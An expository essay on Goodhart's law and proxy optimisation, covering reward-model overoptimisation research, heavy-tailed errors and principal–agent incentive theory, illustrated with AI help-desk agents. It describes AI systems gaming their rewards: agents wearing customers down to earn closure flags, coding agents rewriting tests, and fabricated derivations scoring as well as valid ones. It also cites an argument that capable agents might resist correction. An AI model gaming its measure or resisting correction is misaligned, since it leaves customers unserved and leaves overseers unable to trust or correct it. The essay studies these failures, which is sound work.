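# When feedback loops reward the measure instead of the goal: failures of goal specification in deployed AI and markets

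## Goals, measures and closed loops

Organisations, and increasingly the software they run, use numbers to guide their decisions. A video platform might track minutes watched, a school its pupils' test scores, and a trading program its profit and loss. These numbers stand in for things harder to observe, such as whether viewers are glad they watched or whether pupils have learned anything. If people or machines repeatedly adjust the system to raise the number, they can succeed without advancing the original goal, and may even set it back. Economists call one version of this Goodhart's law, and social scientists call another Campbell's law. AI researchers often call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended.

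The problem of rewarding a measure instead of the goal is older than computers, and AI mostly intensifies it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the importance of such effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure, so they consider them especially critical for AI. This power is also called optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects options for a high score.

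### The help desk

A firm might put an AI agent on its help desk and reward it for every ticket (the record of one customer's request) it closes. The managers want customers' problems solved, which is the intended goal. Their instructions tell the agent to resolve tickets, which is the specified objective. The help-desk software cannot detect directly whether a problem has been resolved, so it marks a ticket "closed" once the customer has stopped writing for a while. The agent is trained on those marks, which are the signal, the data that the system actually receives and adjusts to.

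The optimiser is the program or person that adjusts the agent. Here it is a training program that compares many replies and makes the agent more likely to repeat those followed by a closed flag. It could also be a manager who tries two versions of the agent for a week and keeps the one with more closures. A proxy is any quantity optimised in place of the intended goal.

The agent's replies then affect the next round of the signal through customers' reactions. A customer who reads a reply may write back, thank the agent, or give up and telephone. The flag records only that the customer stopped writing, so it misses the extra calls to the phone line. The optimiser shifts the agent towards replies after which customers stop writing, and next week's customers get replies from the changed agent. If long, confident, slightly off-topic answers make people give up, the agent will produce more of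 them, even if nobody intends it.

Commercial contracts come fairly close to the example. Intercom, which sells help-desk software, charges businesses $0.99 for each "resolution" by its Fin agent. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more, which is an "assumed resolution". The business therefore also pays when a frustrated customer just leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Intercom takes the charge back if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but the rule as written would not catch someone who telephones instead. Because this is a billing rule and not a training method, it is evidence of what earns Intercom money, but not of what Fin learns from.

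### Two gaps

The specification gap is the difference between the goal people intend and the objective they specify. The measurement gap is the difference between that specified objective and the signal they measure.

The measurement gap is easier to see. In an invented example, the current agent resolves 70 of every 100 tickets and another 5 customers give up in silence, so 75 tickets carry the flag. A new version resolves only 60 but causes 25 customers to give up, so 85 tickets carry the flag. An optimiser with access only to flags will pick the new version, even though it is worse by the firm's written standard.

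Vendors and researchers know about this gap and try to narrow it. Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk, another help-desk company, has separated "contained" resolutions, where the customer asked for nothing more, from "verified" ones. After 72 hours without follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether it satisfactorily resolved the request. Conversations that fail the check stay in the contained tier, which does not count against the client's allowance, so a customer's silence alone no longer uses it up. This is a better signal, but the model has only the text of the conversation, so it cannot tell whether a promised refund arrived.

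*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error under a numerical reward. Its developers count the share of conversations closed without a human operator, but they monitor repeat contact separately because a closed conversation does not necessarily mean a resolved problem. The reward for written answers depends on factual precision, judged against the sources the agent retrieved, and on how much of the human operators' verified information the answer covers.

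Better measurement does not narrow the specification gap. Suppose a fault in the firm's billing system charges a thousand customers twice every month. Each customer writes in, and the agent promptly refunds them. Every ticket is resolved and correctly flagged, so the measurement gap is zero, and the signal always moves with the specified objective, the number of resolved tickets. But the same customers are charged twice again the next month. An agent that reported the fault to the engineers would lose a thousand resolved tickets a month, so the optimiser favours one that never mentions it.

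Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, describes a real dispute of this kind. Outside contractors in Texarkana gave undereducated children extra teaching and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. They were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test, which would mean there was no gap between the measure and the goal. Most people found the affair scandalous, which implies that they thought the intended goal was something other than the score.

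### Open and closed loops

A loop is closed when a system's outputs change the signal that drives its next adjustment, and open when they don't. If the firm trains its agent once, on last year's tickets, and then freezes it, the loop is open. The agent may have learned bad behaviors from last year's flags, but training will not make them worse. If the firm instead retrains the agent every week on tickets it handled, the loop is closed.

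A number that someone merely records is also outside any closed loop, and a comparison by Campbell suggests how much this matters. In Chicago, the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people were suspicious of the voting figures and widely trusted the census. Campbell argued that this was because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, whereas the census had until recently played no part in political decisions. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. Still, the quality of the safeguards cannot explain the contrast, because the less trusted figures had the stronger safeguards.

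Feedback in a closed loop can be stabilising or self-reinforcing, which engineers call negative and positive feedback respectively. It is stabilising when a deviation triggers its own correction, as when a room gets too warm and the thermostat cuts the heating. On the help desk, customers who get wrong answers write back, their tickets stay open, and the optimiser makes the agent less likely to give such answers.

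Self-reinforcing feedback widens the gap between the measure and the goal. In a Gartner survey (2026), only 27% of customers said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but if even some of them do, poor service drives away customers whose complaints would have kept tickets open. The share of closed tickets then rises, so the firm sends more traffic to the chatbot, and poor service drives away more customers.

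Stabilising feedback can still be unsafe, because it can hold a system steadily in the wrong state. For example, a thermostat with its sensor next to the oven will keep the rest of the house at the wrong temperature.

### What a loop can update

Freezing the model does not open the loop if something else carries past results forward. The signal can come back through any of these:

- Model weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning on closed flags changes them directly.
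- Training data. If the firm saves closed tickets as examples of good service, the conversations of customers who gave up become lessons for the next model.
- An agent's working memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that change themselves as they work, includes a test prompt for a customer-service agent in which success means a satisfaction score of 90 or higher. The agent's memory gives refunds a success rate of 99.5% and explanations of policy a rate of 2%. The customer then asks what the exchange policy is. Here the weights can stay fixed, and the record still favours handing a refund to somebody who wanted information.
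- Prices. Software that sets prices from past sales changes the price, which changes the next sales figures.
- People's habits. Customers learn to demand a human in their first message, or to skip the chat and telephone.

These change at different speeds. A memory can change within an hour, while habits can take months, so a loop that looks stable after a one-week trial may still be changing.

### Where the idea came from

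*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart noted the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell had been formulating versions of it since 1969. In the 1976 paper, he writes that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to measure. He calls these laws, in the plural, which is apt because the indicator and the activity it measures can be corrupted separately.

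Campbell's police example shows both problems. Some departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could distort the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also distort justice by bargaining with suspects. A burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell relies on, believed that many of these confessions were false. Another example, closer to the help desk, is an employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews.

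Goodhart's version came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation. Each country chose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) that had until then had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but in most countries the breakdown was worst for the aggregate the authorities had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure "for control purposes".

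In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He says the Lucas critique was based on deeper analysis. In that critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes. But Goodhart thinks his own law is rather more general in one respect, because authorities that have set a target often want to show success, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to claim it.

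Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". His complaint is mainly about the specification gap, where an organisation may measure A quite accurately but want B.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) describes her version as more succinct and more general, and it is both, but it leaves out part of Goodhart's point. Goodhart was describing a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, money and incomes. Banks could go on counting money as accurately as before while the count's old link with incomes failed. Strathern's sentence drops the second quantity, so it sounds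 as though the measure itself stops working, always and completely. Her own illustration is milder. The more a university expects its students to get an upper-second degree, the less anyone can learn from the degree about the differences between them.

Manheim and Garrabrant remark that wide use has perhaps made the term ambiguous. They stay close to the original definition, saying that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This definition is more useful for a running loop because one can check whether the goal and the proxy still move together. They can stop doing so for purely mathematical reasons, even when nobody cheats.

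### Bugs, bad goals and malice

Some bad outcomes at the help desk have other causes, such as programming errors. If a bug closes tickets that no one has answered, the count is wrong whether or not anyone optimises it, and fixing the code solves the problem. A Goodhart effect can occur even when every component works as designed. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom business customer writing as bosbeest objected to the assumption that Fin had resolved conversations in which staff later stepped in. The customer asked why anyone would contact a customer in the same chat if not to solve the issue. Intercom answered that it had misdescribed the rule at an event, and that a staff reply does not by itself stop a conversation from counting as a resolution. The software was therefore correctly following the rule that bosbeest objected to. Bugs and loopholes do mix in practice, since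 an optimiser will exploit either if it raises the signal.

A firm may also get what it wanted while its customers are unhappy with the result. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, and Isabelle Zdatny of Qualtrics blamed companies that use AI to cut costs rather than solve problems. Where she is right, the loop may be tracking its intended goal quite well, and a better metric would not help because customers object to the goal itself.

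A mismatch between what an organisation rewards and what it hopes for can be deliberate. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organisations frequently need to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to do it. A help desk that has to be both cheap and helpful is plausibly in that position. This makes a specification gap hard to establish from outside, because it requires knowing what the people responsible wanted, and they may not agree.

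Malice requires someone who works against the goal on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate class, adversarial, for cases where an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. A vendor that built its chatbot to exhaust customers so it could collect the fee would belong in that class. Gaming is broader. It means raising the signal without advancing the intended goal, so it also covers the agent that drifted into exhausting customers because doing so led to closed flags. Both cases could produce the same flag counts. Penalties may deter the vendor, but when the training program causes the behaviour, someone has to change the signal or stop optimising it.

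## Why optimising a proxy can lose the goal

A vendor that exhausts customers on purpose shows only one way for a measure and a goal to come apart. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score. The restaurant with the best average rating in a city probably got there partly by luck.
- Extremal: selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so readings that predicted damage well in ordinary weather will underestimate it in a storm.
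- Causal: whoever uses the measure intervenes in a way that changes the relationship. A company that puts many windmills on a windy site slows the wind that made the site attractive.
- Adversarial: somebody with other goals responds to the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

These often occur together, but they need different remedies. A more accurate rating system would reduce the effect of luck on the restaurant's rating, but a more accurate count of dead cobras would not have stopped people from breeding them.

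### Luck in the score

Suppose a firm is choosing between versions of its help-desk agent. Each version has a true value G, but the firm sees only a score M = G + E, where E is an error. Assume G and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and the same variance.

A version that scores m is worth m/2 on average, so one that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. G and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so their averages for a given score must be equal. Those averages add up to m, so each is m/2. Statisticians write this as E[G | M = m] = m/2, where E stands for "expected value" and not for the error.

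*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general formula that also covers cases where the goal (G) and the error (E) have unequal variances. The expected goal value is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)). If the error has a third of the goal's variance, a version that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 3.

The firm can expect its chosen version to be worth less than its score suggests, but more than a random pick. If G and E both have variance 1 and the firm takes the highest scorer of 100 versions, the expected score is about 3.5 and the expected true value about 1.8. A random pick would be worth 0 on average, and the truly best version about 2.5. On average, the true value rises half as fast as the score, so this kind of luck can't explain a goal that first improves and then gets worse.

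In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extended the normal case to errors that are correlated with the goal. As long as the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the score keeps raising the goal, but the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero. They call this benign Goodhart. A measure can therefore remain a good way to find the best candidates even when it is nearly useless for ranking them against each other.

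### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation above depends on the normal distribution, which makes extreme errors very rare. A score of 4 could come from a goal value of 2 and an error of 2, or from a goal value of 0 and an error of 4. If the goal value and the error both have variance 1, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second, so a high score usually reflects a good deal of real quality.

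In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the proxy's error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary option. Selecting more strictly then finds larger errors instead of better options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens to the goal when a selector keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of options by score:

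| Goal | Error | Effect of tighter selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law with the lighter tail | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Eventually falls without limit |

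*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reports these results as a progression in which further optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

"Harmful" can mean either losing earlier gains or doing worse than a random choice. In the third row, the selector loses its earlier gains and ends up no better than a random choice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for any independent error whose tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. The outcome can be worse than a random choice, as in the last row, only if the error depends on the goal. Tail weight alone doesn't determine how quickly the goal falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors tend to go with bad options, and a lighter error tail made the goal fall faster.

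El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on selection when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their formula implies that a score with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative down to roughly one option in 50 billion. A correlation measured across ordinary options is therefore little help in judging how selective one can safely be.

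Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models have heavy tails. A reward model is a program that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers train a chatbot to score well on it, usually with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from where it started. Heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. A chatbot could raise its average score a lot by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model enormously overrates, and its overall behaviour would barely change.

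The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have this weakness. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the scores were approximately normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. A deliberate search for overrated texts found a top score of only 2.24, against a typical score of 0.33. This is some evidence that optimising a proxy need not lose the goal, but it covers only two fairly small, open models. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality.

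Closed loops are one possible source of heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually acquires a taste for whatever it shows. The test used to choose between recommenders underestimated how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 candidates, test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The candidate with the highest true score had 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates why a test on last year's data can miss a problem that appears only once the system starts changing its users.

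### What the measure leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate measure can mislead if it covers only part of the work. Suppose a help-desk employee has ten hours to divide between answering tickets, which the firm counts, and repairing the faults that cause them, which it doesn't. Let the value of a hours on tickets and b hours on repairs be √(ab), so that an hour of either is worth more when more time goes to the other.

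With five hours on each, the value is 5. If the employee spends nine hours on tickets, the count rises and the value falls to √9 = 3. At ten hours, the count is at its highest and the value is 0.

The count is a useful guide until a reaches 5, because each extra hour on tickets up to that point also raises the value. An employee who spends only one hour on tickets produces a value of 3, the same as one who spends nine. After five hours, the value falls slowly at first. The sixth hour lowers it by only about 0.1, from 5 to √24, but the tenth lowers it by 3. A manager who checked the results soon after the peak would see hardly any damage.

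The arithmetic is the same whether the firm's written objective mentions only tickets, which is a specification gap, or mentions both kinds of work while the software counts only tickets, which is a measurement gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that specifying rewards for AI is closely related to the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for someone whose actions it can't fully observe.

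Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a fixed proxy that includes only some of them. They assume the following:

- The person's utility rises continuously with every attribute, and the proxy rises continuously with every attribute it includes.
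- Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot continues until the proxy is as high as it can go, or goes on raising it without limit.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising. In the ten-hour example, the missing attribute is b, which ends at 0.

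A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. One condition, called compactness, is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The other is that some missing attribute can fall low enough. The ten-hour example does not meet this second condition because nobody can work fewer than zero hours, so the employee can lose no more than the full value of the work.

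Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a person could still benefit from an incomplete proxy. If the robot holds the missing attributes constant, gains on a suitably designed proxy are real gains. If the person can replace the proxy often enough, and the robot wastes nothing, the proxy can follow whichever attributes currently matter most. The help-desk manager would reward tickets until the employee spent five hours on them, and then start rewarding repairs. But replacing the proxy this way assumes the person can measure every attribute when it becomes important, as the philosopher Neth objected in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), and somebody who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

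### How often it happens in reinforcement learning

The theorems show that a decline is possible, but not how common it is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) investigated this in small artificial worlds, such as grids, branching trees and cliffs that an agent could slip off. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to create proxies of varying accuracy. They trained agents on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure.

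In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. In the rest, training to the end did no worse than stopping sooner. That percentage depends on how the worlds and rewards were sampled, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems. But the experiments show that optimising an imperfect proxy as hard as possible doesn't always make the true reward decline.

The pattern has a geometric explanation. One can describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible behaviours then form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction improves on both.

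Optimisation eventually reaches a constraint and must then move along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward. More training reaches more constraints, and the true reward could start falling at any of them. The ten-hour limit is one such constraint. The employee can spend an extra hour on tickets without taking time from repairs only until the ten hours are full.

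This led Karwowski and colleagues to a rule for early stopping, or ending training before the proxy reaches its maximum. The developer first sets an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, then tracks how much proxy reward each training step gains per unit of change in behaviour. Training stops when this gain falls below sin θ multiplied by the size of the proxy reward, because beyond that point at least one true reward consistent with the bound would start to fall.

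The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops when any of the possible true rewards might fall, even if most would still rise. It also depends on θ, and if the developer sets this bound too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, so the rule reduces but does not remove the need to observe the goal.

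### Reward models and language models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-3 series to produce the best-known curves of a goal score rising and then falling as a proxy is optimised. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on its judgements and optimised a language model against each one. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

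They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. They used two methods of optimisation:

- In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score followed d(α − βd).
- In reinforcement learning, the score followed d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for values up to 60,000.

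"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It ended optimisation sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial model, although the paper notes that this finding may depend on its settings.

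Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant, since normally distributed noise cannot produce one. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The experiment covers only a measurement gap, because the gold model's judgements were correct by definition. It does not cover the errors of real human judges, who can prefer answers that merely look good.

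Developers later began training language models directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Overoptimisation evidently persists under these methods, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why the problem takes so many forms. Training compresses many human concerns into one score, so very different answers can get the same score. If a checker scores only the final result, a fabricated derivation can score as well as a valid one, and optimisation will favour fabrication if it is easier.

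Wang and colleagues sort these exploits by their target. A model may exploit surface features (such as length), shortcuts in reasoning, the judge's biases, or the test environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests. They also describe what can happen when developers retrain the judge alongside the model, which Gao and colleagues did not study because they kept their proxies fixed during optimisation. The judge and the model can develop shared blind spots instead of correcting them. The hypothesis helps organise the findings, but it doesn't predict when a particular proxy will fail.

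### Does strong optimisation always end badly?

Some researchers draw a much more general conclusion from these results. Neth sets out a compact version of the argument, and Maier and colleagues a broader one about general-purpose AI. Combined, it goes as follows:

1. Every proxy for a complex goal leaves out or misjudges something that matters.
2. Strong optimisation drives whatever the proxy leaves out to its lowest level.
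3. This makes things worse than they were at the start.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where improvement will turn into decline.
5. Therefore strong optimisation of any imperfect proxy ends badly, unless somebody limits it beforehand.

Maier and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that human preferences are vague, context-dependent and often inconsistent, and that training data are always finite. This is hard to dispute for a goal as broad as satisfying human preferences. But a proxy can be inaccurate and still harmless. A score that doubles every true value is wrong about every option except those worth zero, but it leads to the same choices as the true values would. The argument depends on proxies ranking options wrongly, especially near the top.

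The second premise comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem and holds only under that theorem's assumptions. One is that the missing attributes compete with the measured ones for resources. If polite replies take no more effort than rude ones and do not affect the score, an optimiser gains nothing by making the agent rude. The theorem also describes the result of complete optimisation, and Neth points out that it does not establish how quickly a process gets there. Many real processes stop well short of that point because budgets run out or other forces affect the outcome.

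Neth's main criticism concerns the third premise, compactness. In his example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. Given limited resources, the best possible world has about 3.3 of each, while the world with the most happiness has about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Maximising the proxy reduces total value from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot be what makes proxy optimisation harmful. It also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail there too.

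In another of his examples, the proxy works perfectly. Two activities compete for the same resources, and the measured one is worth twice as much per unit as the other. Putting everything into the measured activity is then the right decision, even though the proxy ignores the other one.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that complete optimisation leaves people worse off than when they started. The ten-hour example satisfies it whenever the employee starts out doing some of both kinds of work.

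This repairs the logic but comes close to assuming the third premise instead of supporting it. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. That seems reasonable for a functioning school or health service. It is less convincing where conditions are poor and the proxy covers most of what is wrong, so somebody has to check the condition case by case.

For the fourth premise, Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can express the true goal mathematically, so nobody can know how its tails compare with those of the error. They consider harmful optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Their argument is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure the risk, and tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest the opposite for the reward models they examined. People can also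 learn something about a goal without a formula for it. For example, expert judgements can bound the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' rule.

Someone who can't predict when optimising a proxy will start to harm the goal may still notice when it happens. Neth suggests optimising a proxy while things are improving, stopping when they get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult, because harm may be delayed or have some other cause. The first loss may also be small, as in the ten-hour example, where it was only 0.1.

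Maier and colleagues want a limit set in advance, either by ending training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. Their argument depends on the claim that highly capable AI agents would come to resist correction, so nobody could stop them once the decline became visible. Anyone who accepts that claim has good reason to want a limit in advance, even without knowing where the peak is. The argument is much weaker for a help desk, where a manager who notices the problem late can restore last month's agent.

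## How people and firms respond to being paid by a number

Once people know which number decides their pay, they can work out for themselves how to raise it. This is the principal–agent problem again, with a person or a firm as the agent and whoever pays them as the principal. A firm can't undo what its staff, suppliers or customers have learned the way it can restore an earlier version of its software.

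### Several tasks, one of them measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage, even though economic theory predicted that employers would tie pay closely to results. The usual explanation was that bonuses expose workers to risk they dislike. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus also changes how workers divide their attention.

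Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which standardised tests don't capture. Both can be right, and the model works out which effect is larger:

1. The agent decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort has a personal cost.
2. The principal benefits from the efforts but can't see them. The principal sees only a measure, which reflects effort on some of the tasks plus random noise.
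3. The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of the measure.
4. The agent adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns.
5. The principal anticipates this and chooses the α that gives the largest joint surplus, which is the value of the work minus the agent's cost of effort and the cost of bearing risk.

The fixed sum doesn't affect effort. It only settles how the two of them share the surplus.

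Suppose the test measures effort on basic skills (task 1) but not on higher-order thinking (task 2), and teachers do some of both. The best rate is then

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. The C terms measure how the cost of extra effort on one task changes with effort on that task or the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort a teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The denominator accounts for risk, with r measuring how much the teacher dislikes risk and σ² measuring the noise in the test.

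A weak incentive can be better than a strong one even when the test measures basic skills perfectly. Suppose the test has no noise, effort on basic skills and effort on thinking skills are each worth 1 per unit, and each extra unit on basic skills displaces 0.75 units on thinking skills. The best rate of pay for basic skills is then 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, a quarter of what it would be if basic skills were the whole job. If each unit displaces more than one unit of equally valuable work, the best rate is negative. But if practising basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, the school should pay more than 1.

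In some cases the best bonus is zero. Suppose a builder is renovating a house, and the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who use this example, assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner without some of this unmeasured care, that an hour is equally tiring however the builder spends it, and that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

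Builders on a fixed wage don't mind how they divide their work between speed and care, so they will follow the owner's instructions. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour on speed pay better than an hour on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. The value of the job then falls to zero, as it did for the employee who spent all ten hours on tickets. A fixed wage is therefore best even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

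The sudden collapse comes from assuming that hours spent on the two tasks are perfectly interchangeable. A builder who gets bored with one task, or takes pride in the other, would shift only some of their hours. The assumption that the builder will work without a bonus matters more, because without it a fixed wage would produce no work at all.

Instead of using weak incentives, an employer in the model can also limit competing activities, or split jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. Splitting jobs works only if the tasks can be separated, which is doubtful for basic skills and thinking skills taught in the same lesson.

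Evidence from business fits the model reasonably well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, some of which used their own sales staff in one district and independent representatives in another. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring an individual's sales. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. According to the model, this is because franchisees own the long-term value of the restaurant and so have a reason to look after it. The firms in these comparisons chose their own arrangements, so other explanations remain possible. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that home renovation contracts may lack deadline clauses because owners often change the plans, which would make such a clause meaningless.

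### What makes a measure worth paying for

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their risk and distortion rather than by how closely they have followed the goal in the past. Risk is the variation in a measure that the agent can't control. Distortion concerns how well the effects of the agent's actions on the measure match their effects on the goal.

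A measure can follow the goal closely and still be useless as an incentive if the actions that raise the measure don't also raise the goal. Suppose a help desk's ticket closures and customer satisfaction both rise in quiet weeks and fall in busy ones. Across a year they could be almost perfectly correlated because both depend on how busy the desk is. If the staff can raise closures by ending conversations early, and this does nothing for satisfaction, a bonus for closures will only make conversations shorter.

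Distortion can eliminate most of the surplus from an employee's work. Suppose an employee puts effort a into tickets and b into repairs, at a personal cost of ½(a² + b²), and the firm gains 3a + 4b. If the firm could pay for that gain directly, the employee would choose a = 3 and b = 4, for a surplus of 12.5. If it can pay only for a, the best rate is 3, so the employee chooses a = 3 and does no repairs, and the surplus is 4.5.

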